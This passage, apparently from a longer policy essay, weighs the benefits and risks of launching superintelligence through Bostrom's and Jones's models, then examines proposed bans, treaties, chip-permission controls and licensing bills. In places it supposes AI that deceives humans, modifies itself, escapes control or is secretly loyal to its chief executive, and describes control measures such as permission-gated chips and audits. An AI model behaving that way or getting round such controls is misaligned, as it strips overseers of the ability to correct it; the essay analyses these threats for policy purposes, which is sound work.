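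Attackers and defenders in the PHP episode had access to similar AI, so it is better evidence about a world with many equal holders than about a monopoly. The defenders also had an advantage that is unusual in other fields, because they could write a fix once and copy it to millions of machines.

Hacking tests could show how much a lead in AI helps an attacker. AISI's simulated networks do not yet include active defenders, so a model's success there may overstate what it could do to a well-guarded company. Researchers could add a defending team, give it AI that is six months older than the attacker's, then twelve months older, and see when the defence fails. If the defence held against a much stronger attacker, a short lead in superintelligence would look less decisive, at least for hacking. No comparable experiment is possible for a new plague, so people would have to judge that danger without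 one.

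## Do the benefits justify the risk?

Someone who accepts that misuse could be catastrophic might still want to build superintelligence, because it might save nearly everyone now alive from disease and old age. About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that people alive today should often accept a very large risk of disaster to prevent most of those deaths, even though his vulnerable world hypothesis is often useful to supporters of a ban.

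Other writers have compared building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette, which a person can safely refuse to do. Bostrom thinks risky heart surgery is a better comparison, because refusing surgery has its own risk. A patient with advanced coronary disease may die on the operating table, but without the operation he will probably die within months.

### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom begins by comparing launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, since global life expectancy is about 73 and the median person is a little over 30. He assumes a superintelligence could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07 percent. People would then live roughly another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

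Let *x* be the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching then gives people an expected (1 − *x*) × 1,400 more years of life. This is more than 40 years if *x* is below about 97 percent.

The general condition also allows for life becoming better or worse. Launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

where

- *m*₀ is a person's yearly risk of death without superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5 percent);
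- *m*₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch (1/1,400, or about 0.07 percent);
- *q*₀ is the quality of a year of life without superintelligence;
- *q*₁ is the quality of a year of life after a successful launch.

If life is equally good either way, the two *q*s cancel and the acceptable risk is 97 percent. If life after the launch is twice as good, the acceptable risk rises to 98.6 percent. The number of extra years matters much more. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the acceptable risk would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life after the launch were also twice as good.

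Bostrom considers 1,400 years a conservative figure because a superintelligence could also prevent many of the accidents and infections that kill young people. But the figure holds only if the medicine works and everyone gets it.

### Waiting for a safer launch

Developers could also make the technology safer before launching it. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, safety work reduces the launch risk by a steady proportion each year while people continue to die at the usual rate. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*), where *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk.

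If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, people should launch superintelligence once the risk reaches about 19 percent. Starting from 50 percent, that takes 9.4 years. If safety work halves the risk every year, they should wait until it is about 3 percent, which takes 3.9 years. If the risk falls by 1 percent a year, they should launch at once, because too many people would die while waiting for a small improvement.

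Bostrom then changes the assumptions one at a time. He first supposes that people care less about years further in the future, discounting them by 3 percent annually. Centuries of extra life are then worth much less, so the acceptable risk of an immediate launch falls from 97 percent to about 44 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait grows from 9.4 years to 11.3. If it falls by only 1 percent a year, the best wait is 29 years instead of none.

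Next, he supposes that life after the launch would be twice as good. This makes people more impatient, and the wait falls from 11.3 years to 6.7. Finally, he assumes that each extra year is worth a little less than the one before, since most people would not bet their lives on a coin toss that might double the years they have left. This brings the wait back up to 8.4 years.

A more elaborate version separates the time before anyone can build the technology from a deliberate pause afterwards. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can test it and use it in their work. He therefore often recommends "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning developing the system quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

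In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, on which only the interests of people who exist now count, and leaves the interests of future generations for later work. He also writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. When readers objected to the person-affecting view, he replied that he would not defend it as correct, but that it might be part of a more plausible view.

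### Misuse after a successful launch

Unlike the risk of heart surgery, which ends once the patient survives the operation, the risk of misuse continues after a superintelligence is successfully launched. Bostrom treats misuse mainly as a danger before the launch, when weaker AI might spread biological weapons or help to start a major war. In his models, this danger is a reason to keep any pause short. He hopes that an aligned superintelligence would counter such threats, but one that obeyed the people who control it could also be used to create them.

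The following calculation, which is not Bostrom's and uses invented risk figures, adds continuing misuse to his formula. Let *h* be the yearly chance, after a successful launch, that some holder kills everyone. Each person's yearly risk of death is then *m*₁ + *h*, and life expectancy is 1/(*m*₁ + *h*).

| Yearly chance that misuse kills everyone | Life expectancy after launch | Acceptable launch risk |
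|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,400 years | 97% |
| 0.1% | 583 years | 93% |
| 1% | 93 years | 57% |
| 2% | 48 years | 17% |
| 2.5% | 39 years | None |

If the chance of catastrophic misuse is 2.5 percent a year, launching superintelligence shortens people's lives even if the launch itself is perfectly safe. The break-even point is about 2.4 percent, which is the yearly death rate before launch (*m*₀) minus the yearly death rate from other causes after it (*m*₁). Discounting the future does not change this figure. Five holders would reach it if each had about a half-percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, as would a billion holders with a chance of one in 40 billion each. If life after the launch were twice as good as before, the break-even point would rise to 4.9 percent.

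These results give only limited support to a ban. If misuse carried a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, humanity would have a 37 percent chance of lasting a century. People alive today would still gain from launching superintelligence if the risk from the launch itself were below 57 percent, because they have so little time left that they could live longer even in a very dangerous world.

How long the danger lasts also matters a great deal. If the 1 percent risk disappeared after ten years, life expectancy would be about 1,270 years, and the acceptable launch risk would again be almost 97 percent. If it lasted 50 years, life expectancy would be about 860 years. In the model, most of the damage from misuse comes from the risk continuing indefinitely, which Friederich fears would happen with an AI that keeps obeying whoever controls it.

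Another important assumption is that people would otherwise keep dying at today's rate. Suppose ordinary medicine, or AI too narrow to be dangerous, raised remaining life expectancy to 200 years. A yearly misuse risk of 0.43 percent would then be enough to make launching a bad bet. Bostrom agrees that better medicine would justify a longer wait. He thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for much safer technology if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years. He does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, but a supporter of a ban could reasonably want to spend heavily on finding out.

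The formula handles tyranny less well than death because, under it, enough extra years can make up for almost any loss of freedom. If a ruler made everybody's life a tenth as good as it is now but let them live for 1,400 years, the acceptable launch risk would still be 71 percent. Few people would trade their current life for a 71 percent chance of death and a 29 percent chance of centuries under such a ruler.

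Some lives might also be worse than no life at all, and extending them would do harm. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that this could happen if powerful people aligned AI to themselves and kept everyone else in inescapable servitude. Another reader replied that servitude would have no economic purpose once machines do everything better than people. That is true of forced labor, but some rulers enjoy dominating others for its own sake.

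### Who dies and who lives longer

Bostrom mentions in a footnote that *x* can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that a launch would kill. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that a launch certain to kill 97 percent of people and let the other 3 percent live for 1,400 years then counts the same as a launch with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. Most people would find the first launch monstrous. The reader argued that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should consider the second worse, since the survivors of the first could have children.

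Bostrom replied that he had meant only that, under his assumptions, launching raises life expectancy at any risk below 97 percent, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. He added that killing people chosen by lottery may be wrong in a way that allowing technological progress is not, even if the consequences are equally bad. The distinction is fair, but developers who knowingly launched a system with a high risk of killing everyone would be gambling with the lives of people who had not agreed to it, which is more than allowing progress.

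The benefits could also be very unequal. Another reader suggested that only billionaires might live for 1,400 years. If only about 3,000 people got the treatment, average life expectancy would rise by roughly four and a half hours, and the acceptable risk of universal death would fall from 97 percent to about one in 80,000. Such an extreme outcome is unlikely if treatment is cheap. But a selfish holder might ration it anyway, because people who depended on him for every extra decade of life would be reluctant to rebel.

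Even if everyone got the treatment, the best launch date would differ from person to person. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and may not live to see a later one. He thinks that giving extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice do, would justify going faster. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country would lose less by waiting decades for a safer system.

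### People who do not exist yet

Much of the anger at Bostrom's paper concerns the people it leaves out. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician strongly influenced by Bostrom's earlier work, calls the person-affecting restriction a "deniability clause" in his essay *Full speed ahead!* He thinks it lets Bostrom publish reckless conclusions and then say they are only the results of a calculation. He also objects that most of the analysis counts people's well-being and ignores much of what they want. Häggström himself cares about future generations, but the calculation leaves out this preference even though it belongs to a living person.

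Philosophers often work out what a view implies without endorsing it, and Bostrom says openly which view he is examining in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Häggström's more practical worry is that policymakers will use the paper as a guide, and that it will encourage Amodei to race ahead. One reader expected people to quote it loosely to support faster development, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible. The comparison with surgery is much more memorable than the paragraph about future generations.

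Giving future people even modest weight makes the best wait before launch much longer. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran its simplest timing model, assuming people would give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy to protect future generations. With a launch risk that started at 20 percent and fell by a tenth each year, the best wait rose from 8 months to 11 years. The longer wait would cut the risk at launch from about 19 percent to 6 percent, and people could still expect about 1,000 years of life. If they would give up half their life expectancy, the best wait was at least 28 years in every case the reader examined.

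A continuing risk of misuse makes the difference even larger. In an invented example, humanity without superintelligence has a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, so it can expect to last about 1,000 years. Superintelligence would remove that danger but add a 1 percent yearly chance that a holder kills everyone, which would cut humanity's expected future to about 100 years. People alive today would still gain, because their life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 93. On these numbers, though, someone who cares about all future generations should refuse to launch even a superintelligence that is certain to work.

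Philosophers have long disagreed about how much weight future people deserve. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction, Would That Be So Bad?*, Torres distinguishes three kinds of view. On "equivalence" views, extinction is bad only because of how it happens, for example if it causes suffering and early deaths. "Further-loss" views also count the loss of everything that later generations would have had. "Pro-extinction" views hold that it would be better if humanity no longer existed, though people who hold them can still condemn a violent extinction. Bostrom's calculation fits best with the first kind, and much of his earlier work with the second. In 2003 he argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely, judged from an impersonal perspective that also counts possible future people.

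### Economic growth against extinction

Superintelligence could make people much richer as well as lengthen their lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones compares this gain in wealth with the risk of extinction.

In Jones's first model, each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent but carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or about six times the average person's yearly consumption of about $40,000. A 1 percent chance of losing that is equivalent to losing 6 percent of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain, so using the AI is worthwhile at first. As people get richer, they value their lives more relative to further consumption, and they should stop using the AI once a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption.

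How long people should use the AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to them. If every doubling of consumption brings the same increase in well-being, they should use it for 40 years. By then they would be 55 times richer and would have taken a one in three chance of extinction. If well-being instead approaches a ceiling, as it does in many economic models, they should stop after 4.5 years, when they would be 57 percent richer and would have taken a 4 percent risk. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, they should not use the AI at all, even under the first assumption.

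Jones made up the 1 and 2 percent figures for illustration. This version of his model is useful for thinking about misuse because the danger grows with every year of use, as it would if dangerous people continued to control obedient systems.

In his second model, people face a one-time risk of extinction when they adopt the technology. The table gives the highest risk worth taking under different assumptions. The "risk aversion" number measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and the ceiling on well-being applies whenever this number is above 1.

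| What AI provides | Risk aversion 1.01 | Risk aversion 2 | Risk aversion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent yearly growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10 percent growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

With a risk aversion of 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, because a billionaire gets little out of another billion. But halving the death rate in the model, which extends life expectancy from 100 years to 200, raises the acceptable risk to more than 25%. Jones explains that lower mortality is "in the same units" as extinction risk, so its value does not shrink as people get richer.

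This also helps explain Bostrom's high figures. The case for taking a large risk depends mostly on superintelligence extending life dramatically. If it mostly brought cheaper goods and faster growth, people who valued their lives as highly as Jones assumes should accept a risk of a few percent at most.

In Jones's model, caring more about the future can make people more or less cautious. With unlimited consumption and a risk aversion of 2, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 percent to 3.1 percent. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 percent to 91 percent, because all later generations would live longer too. This result assumes that people would never halve the death rate without AI. If they would do so a century or two later anyway, most future generations would get the benefit without the risk.

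Jones acknowledges that his models treat a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people, and that many people would disagree. The models also leave out spending on safety. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) cites a 2025 estimate by Jones that it would be worth spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year to avert catastrophic risk from AI.

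### Why selfish people would take bigger risks

The people who decide when to launch a superintelligence may not weigh everyone's interests. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder that compares the danger of launching with the danger of waiting. A version of this model shows why selfish people would launch too early.

Let *p* be the current chance that a launch would be catastrophic, *r* the yearly rate at which safety work reduces that chance, and *m* the yearly chance of losing everything in some other way while waiting. Waiting another year raises the chance of a good outcome by about *r* × *p* because the launch would be safer, and lowers it by about *m* × (1 − *p*) because of the other dangers. The two effects are equal when *p* = *m*/(*m* + *r*), so the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to that level.

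If safety work reduces the risk by 10 percent a year, the answers for different deciders are very different:

- Humanity as a whole, with a 0.1 percent yearly chance of extinction from other causes, should wait until the launch risk is about 1 percent.
- A government that sees a 1 percent yearly chance of destruction in a war would launch at about 9 percent.
- A person who cares only about living longer, and has a 2.5 percent yearly chance of dying, would launch at about 19 percent.
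- A dictator with a 10 percent yearly chance of death or overthrow would launch at about 49 percent.

None of these people has to be malicious or miscalculate to take the risk. The dictator will probably lose everything within a decade or so anyway, and he gives no weight to the billions of people who would otherwise keep what they have. Competition also makes the risk more attractive. If a company's leaders fear that a rival will launch first and take control of everything, waiting looks more dangerous to them, though it may make little difference to most other people which company wins.

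Safety improvements can even lead selfish people to launch a superintelligence. If a new technique cuts the risk of launching from 30 percent to 15 percent, a person who cares only about his own survival would stop waiting. Humanity would be better off if somebody stopped him and researchers kept working until the risk was near 1 percent.

A selfish person who controls a superintelligence and plans to rule the world counts other people's misuse as a danger but his own as a reward. Jones's model suggests that rich people should be more cautious than poor people, since they gain less from extra consumption. But this is little reassurance if the person in control wants power or fame that his wealth has not already given him.

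### What people would accept

Häggström thinks that nobody should launch a superintelligence without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He does not ask for unanimity, which he admits would amount to a blanket prohibition. He suspects that if an average person were asked what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, they would not name even 1 percent and would think the question was crazy. His guess is not based on a poll, but it is plausible because most people have never shown much interest in living for centuries, and governments give it little priority.

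Survey evidence on related questions is mixed. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader cited a study by Schubert and colleagues in which people asked a simple, unqualified question did not find human extinction uniquely bad. This suggests that many people think mainly about those already alive, as Bostrom does in his model. Other readers answered that people clearly care about humanity's future, and that governments plan for nuclear waste hundreds of years ahead. Even someone who thinks only about living people may refuse to risk her own children's lives.

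Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over to show that old people want to go on living. More than two-thirds of the patients would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This supports his view, but it also means that most of them valued a year of excellent health at most about 9 percent more than a year of their present lives, far below the twofold and tenfold improvements in some of his calculations. However, the patients were considering only better health, and superintelligence might offer much more.

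Asking people only about the risk of launching a superintelligence would not show whether they consent to the launch. A woman of 70 might accept a 5 percent chance of death in exchange for centuries of healthy life, but change her mind on learning that one company or president would decide who got the life-extending treatment.

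## The restrictions that have been proposed

None of the main proposals to restrict superintelligence was in force in December 2026. They range in length from a single sentence to a British draft law with 42 sections. Most of their supporters mainly fear losing control of AI, so how much each proposal would do about misuse depends on its wording. A ban on AI that nobody can control would still let a would-be dictator build an AI that obeyed him, and governments could still build superintelligence if a ban applied only to companies.

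### A statement and an American bill

The shortest proposal is the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Hardin (2026) explains in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* that the institute defines superintelligence as an AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The Statement is a public appeal, so nobody enforces it and it carries no penalties. One signatory, the AI researcher Stuart Russell, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures, although the Statement itself uses the word "prohibition".

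Requiring that superintelligence be developed "controllably" does little to prevent misuse, because a superintelligence that always obeyed one president would be perfectly controllable. Protection against misuse therefore depends largely on how scientists interpret "safely". Yoshua Bengio, who also signed, wants AI that is "fundamentally incapable of harming people, whether through misalignment or malicious use". By that standard, the ban would last until somebody could build a system that refused its owner's harmful orders. If "safely" meant only that the system would not escape, the ban would end just as selfish people became able to rely on the technology.

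The second condition, public support, might protect people better, since voters could refuse to let one company or government have so much power. But the Statement doesn't specify how much support is enough or which country's public counts. The institute published an American poll with the Statement, in which 64 percent wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported the current lack of regulation. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That goes further than the poll result, because someone can want regulation and still want their own country to build superintelligence first.

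The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is meant to impose a permanent ban and has no conditions for lifting it. The full text, published on 23 September 2026, seems to define superintelligence more narrowly than the sponsors' summary. According to Stan (2026), *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the first part of the definition covers only systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, not those that match it across a broad range.

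The bill would also immediately pause work on less capable systems if their training used 10^25 or more computing operations. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The administration could therefore shorten the pause by hiring quickly or prolong it by leaving posts empty. After the pause, Stan reports, any company that built or sold such systems would need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit their plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public.

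Under the bill, individuals would face sentences of up to 20 years, and companies what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty", which *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Ganglani, 2026) describes as dissolution by court order. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from other AI systems and the destruction of any superintelligence.

This ban would cover even a superintelligence that obeyed its owner, because the definition depends on what a system can do. The bill also forbids "precursor" traits, which cover both loss of control and misuse. An AI that can deceive humans or modify its own functions might escape control, while one that can help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons is dangerous largely because of its users.

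The bill is less clear about governments. The sponsors' summary forbids any "person or entity" to develop or deploy superintelligence, but it does not mention the armed forces or intelligence agencies. American courts usually presume that "person" in a federal law does not include the federal government unless Congress makes that plain. "Entity" might include it, but a president's lawyers could argue that it does not. The new department would also be part of the cabinet, so the president could dismiss its head. The ban would therefore probably protect much better against misuse by a company's chief executive than against misuse by a president.

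It is unclear whether the sponsors have formally introduced the bill. Stan and Ganglani report that they introduced it on 23 September, but Roll Call described the proposal that day as "as-yet unnumbered", and a bill gets its number when a member introduces it. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) says the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, even though several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI. The Alliance for Secure AI, an AI safety campaign group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but preferred "a more measured approach".

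### The British bill

In early September 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour member of parliament, introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons. The non-profit ControlAI had drafted it with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents a national ban as a first step towards an international agreement.

ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence by its power instead of its intelligence. An AI qualifies if it can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police. An AI could meet this definition without being better than humans at most things, for example if it were good enough at hacking to paralyse the army. The list strangely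 omits Parliament and the courts, although a system that could overpower the police could presumably overpower judges too.

Sobel told Parliament that a superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres, under no one's command". The definition in his bill also covers an AI under a general's command, which could be just as capable of neutralizing the government as a rogue one.

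Anyone who intentionally or recklessly developed a superintelligence could go to prison for life, and so could anyone who intentionally deployed or operated one. The ban on operating one matters for misuse because it would apply to a thief who had not helped build the system. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, with further fines for each day the violation continued. The Home Secretary could send inspectors, suspend a company's work, or issue emergency directions. These directions could last up to six months and apply even to a company that had broken no rule.

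After a conviction, the system and everything used to build it would be forfeit to the government. The court would have to order their destruction, except for items needed as evidence or for an investigation. That exception could leave officials with a working superintelligence, which is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the bill. A safer rule would let investigators keep documents and training records but never the complete model.

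The draft also restricts three kinds of "precursor":

- **Resources** are measurable inputs, starting with compute. Large suppliers would have to keep a register of their customers, how much each customer used and for what purpose. Any supplier who suspected an offence would have to report it.
- **Skills** are four abilities that suggest an AI is approaching superintelligence: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technologies such as weapons. Developers would have to take precautions against improving these skills, such as filtering what an AI learns from.
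- **Accelerants** are research goals that would make superintelligence much more likely. The draft names only one, the automation of AI research, and makes pursuing it a crime with the same maximum penalty as developing superintelligence.

Deliberately improving a precursor skill would also count as helping to develop a superintelligence, and would carry a life sentence. Good intentions would be no defence. A British company that trained a model to break into banks' computers to help the banks fix security weaknesses might therefore commit one of the most serious offences in the bill.

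#### What "independently" means

Under the draft, an AI has a precursor skill only if it can use that skill "independently". It meets this condition if it could use the skill while people played only a nominal part, did no more than provide resources, access or labour at its direction, or lacked meaningful control over the important steps. The rules can therefore cover systems that follow orders as well as rogue AI.

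Suppose a man tells an AI to make a deadly virus and gives it no further help. If the AI can design the virus, order the materials and hire a laboratory, it has the skill independently, even though it did what he wanted. The same is true if it talks an untrained student through the laboratory work, because the student is only following its directions. But an AI does not have the skill independently if it can only answer narrow questions while an experienced virologist chooses the virus, plans the experiments and interprets each result, because the virologist is directing the important steps.

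The test therefore distinguishes an AI that can do the work itself from one that only helps an expert do it. An obedient superintelligence would still meet the test, whoever controlled it and however closely they watched, because it could do nearly everything itself. The test is much less useful against weaker AI used by skilled people. A state weapons programme could benefit greatly from a model that was useless to a novice, and the rules on precursor skills would not apply to that model. The main definition of superintelligence does not require independence, but a specialist tool of this kind would probably still fall outside it.

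The rule on automated AI research has a weaker test than the rule on skills. AI does research with "material autonomy" if it determines or materially influences the goals, designs or methods, and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage. A company could let AI agents do all the research and have one engineer sign off on every stage. "Nominal or perfunctory" human involvement does not count under the test for skills, but the test for research has no such wording. The engineer's signature might be enough to escape the ban on accelerants, although the company could still break other parts of the law. A selfish owner would probably be willing to approve every stage himself. Parliament could close the gap by requiring meaningful approval.

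The draft's definition of manipulation has another gap. It covers an AI that can persuade people to do something seriously harmful, but not one that persuades them to express a political opinion that human rights law protects. This exception protects free speech, and without it an AI that argued well might be illegal. But it also excludes much of the propaganda someone might use to win a country's consent to his rule. He would break the law only if his AI met the main definition or had one of the other forbidden skills.

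#### Applying the law to the government

Acts of Parliament do not bind the Crown, the legal name for the British state, unless they do so expressly or by necessary implication. The two parts of ControlAI's draft on superintelligence and on precursors expressly bind it. If a prime minister ordered the Ministry of Defence to build an obedient superintelligence in secret, the civil servants and engineers who worked on it would be committing a crime that carried a life sentence. That would give them a strong reason to refuse, and the draft would also protect people who report offences.

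The draft is weak on enforcement against the government. Its Crown clauses do not cover the part on inspections and suspension notices, and those powers belong to the Home Secretary, whom the prime minister can dismiss. The police could still investigate and a court could still convict, but an inspector would be unlikely to inspect a secret government laboratory. An independent inspectorate that reported to Parliament would be a better safeguard. The draft lets the Home Secretary delegate enforcement to a public authority but does not require it, and the Home Secretary would remain responsible.

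The law would apply only if a substantial part of the work took place in the United Kingdom, so a company could avoid it by moving the work abroad. For that reason, the draft would require the government to seek a worldwide ban, with inspections, and to help convene a ministerial meeting on the subject every six months.

The bill Sobel introduced seems close to ControlAI's draft, but may not be identical. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes the bill's definition, which differs from the draft's only in using "capability" instead of "capabilities". It also confirms the restrictions on precursors, the duty to seek a global ban, and penalties of large fines or imprisonment. It does not mention the life sentence or the Crown, so those parts of the draft may have changed. Losing the clause that binds the Crown would matter most, because the ban would then probably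 not apply to the state.

Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, meaning it comes from an individual legislator rather than the government. Pinsent Masons notes that such bills very rarely become law, because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack the government's support.

### Limits on computing power

A ban in one country would not stop people elsewhere from building a superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Scher and colleagues presented a draft treaty at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical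 AI (IASEAI).

The treaty would regulate the amount of computation used to train an AI, which inspectors can measure more easily than intelligence. It would forbid new training that used more than 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for training that used between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave anything smaller unrestricted. The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold for the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill. The treaty would therefore prohibit training runs as large as those for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 operations) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24), which the American pause would allow.

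Under the treaty, nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each did 10^15 operations a second, they would pass the lower computation threshold in about a week but need about two years to reach the upper one. The limit on chips would therefore do more to prevent large secret projects than small ones. Better algorithms can produce a more capable AI from the same amount of computation, so the treaty would also restrict research that brought superintelligence closer or made violations harder to detect.

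These rules would apply whether or not an AI is obedient, so they would stop a dictator's new training project as well as a careless company's. A treaty signed today would prevent the next generation of models but leave existing ones with whoever has them. Scher and colleagues want people to keep using current models, which they regard as safe, but they wrote before OpenAI judged that Astra had critical hacking capabilities.

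The treaty also leaves some doubt about when the halt should end. The paper's summary includes misuse among the risks that humanity should deal with first, but the main argument is for a halt until researchers solve the critical problems of alignment. Solving them could mean only getting an AI to do what its makers want, which would leave the same gap as the Statement. A treaty aimed at both misuse and misalignment would need a separate condition about who could direct the technology and who could stop them.

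The treaty would bind governments directly. It would start with an Executive Council of the United States and China, and other powerful states might join later. Economic sanctions could put pressure on countries that stayed out. The United States and China could each investigate the other independently, and each would have a strong reason to look for a secret project in the other. Neither would have much reason to object if the other used existing AI against its own citizens. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan creates some risk of authoritarian rule, but they think the risk is smaller than on the current path.

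The treaty has little political support. In the week that Sanders and Casar published their bill, President Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He also said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

#### Chips that need permission

In Chapter 8 of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025) distinguishes AI that governments should prohibit from AI they should manage. He says they should prohibit runaway development towards superintelligence, with definitions as precise as possible, and manage powerful general-purpose AI, which already exists and involves many grey areas. He also proposes building some of the limits into the chips themselves.

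Aguirre's chips, like those that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose, would stop working unless an authority kept renewing their permission. Each chip could also contain a list of the other chips it may connect to, which would limit the size of any cluster. Another control, a limit on how fast a model could run, would address Aguirre's worry about an AI that thinks much faster than the people in charge of it.

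Most of the other proposals try to stop anyone from *building* a superintelligence, but chips that need regularly renewed permission to run could also stop someone from *using* one. Suppose a chief executive ordered an obedient superintelligence to take over the government. If her chips' permission had to be renewed every hour, a regulator could stop the attempt by refusing to renew it, without having to fight the AI, provided she had no unrestricted chips and the AI could not break the controls. This system would be very dangerous if one ruler controlled the permissions, since he could switch off everyone else's AI and keep his own running. Requiring approval from several countries or institutions would reduce that danger, but would also make it easier for one of them to block legitimate work.

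Aguirre wants governments to restrict companies and to agree to limits on themselves. His chapter is a policy proposal, not a draft law, and it sets no criminal penalty.

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the U.S. Senate on 25 March 2026, with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as his partner in the House. The bill would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed a law on AI safety, and would restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable laws. A moratorium on construction would slow companies that need more computers, but it would not restrict anyone who already had enough. It could also help established companies by preventing new rivals from catching up.

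### Licences, audits and power to block models

Other proposals in Congress would let companies keep developing advanced AI under government supervision. An early one was Senator Josh Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025. Legisletter's *S. 2938* describes a compulsory review of the most powerful models by the Department of Energy, with fines of at least $1 million a day for companies that do not comply. The minimum fine would come to $365 million a year, which might not deter a company hoping to control the world's economy. The bill's latest recorded action was its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025.

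By December 2026 three newer bills had attracted more attention. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in when the government would step in and how much it could demand.

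The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan House bill in July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes how the bill would give the largest developers the most duties, including independent audits, assessments of catastrophic risk and reports of serious incidents. The original sponsors wanted uniform national rules to avoid a patchwork of state laws. Representative Lori Trahan dropped that aim in her later revision, but Hashim and colleagues consider it the least prescriptive of the three bills, with no binding federal safety standards.

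Auditors could discover that a company's AI was secretly loyal to its chief executive, but only if they looked for it. Many audits focus on whether a model escapes its limits or helps outsiders make weapons. The FRONTIER Act would better protect people from misuse by developers if its assessments of catastrophic risk explicitly covered what a company's own leaders could do with the model.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect turn the Trump administration's current approach into law. Requiring approval before release is a sensible way to keep dangerous AI from the public, but someone planning a coup would have no reason to release his best model, since he could use it himself inside the company. A licence that applied to training or internal use would be more effective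 against him.

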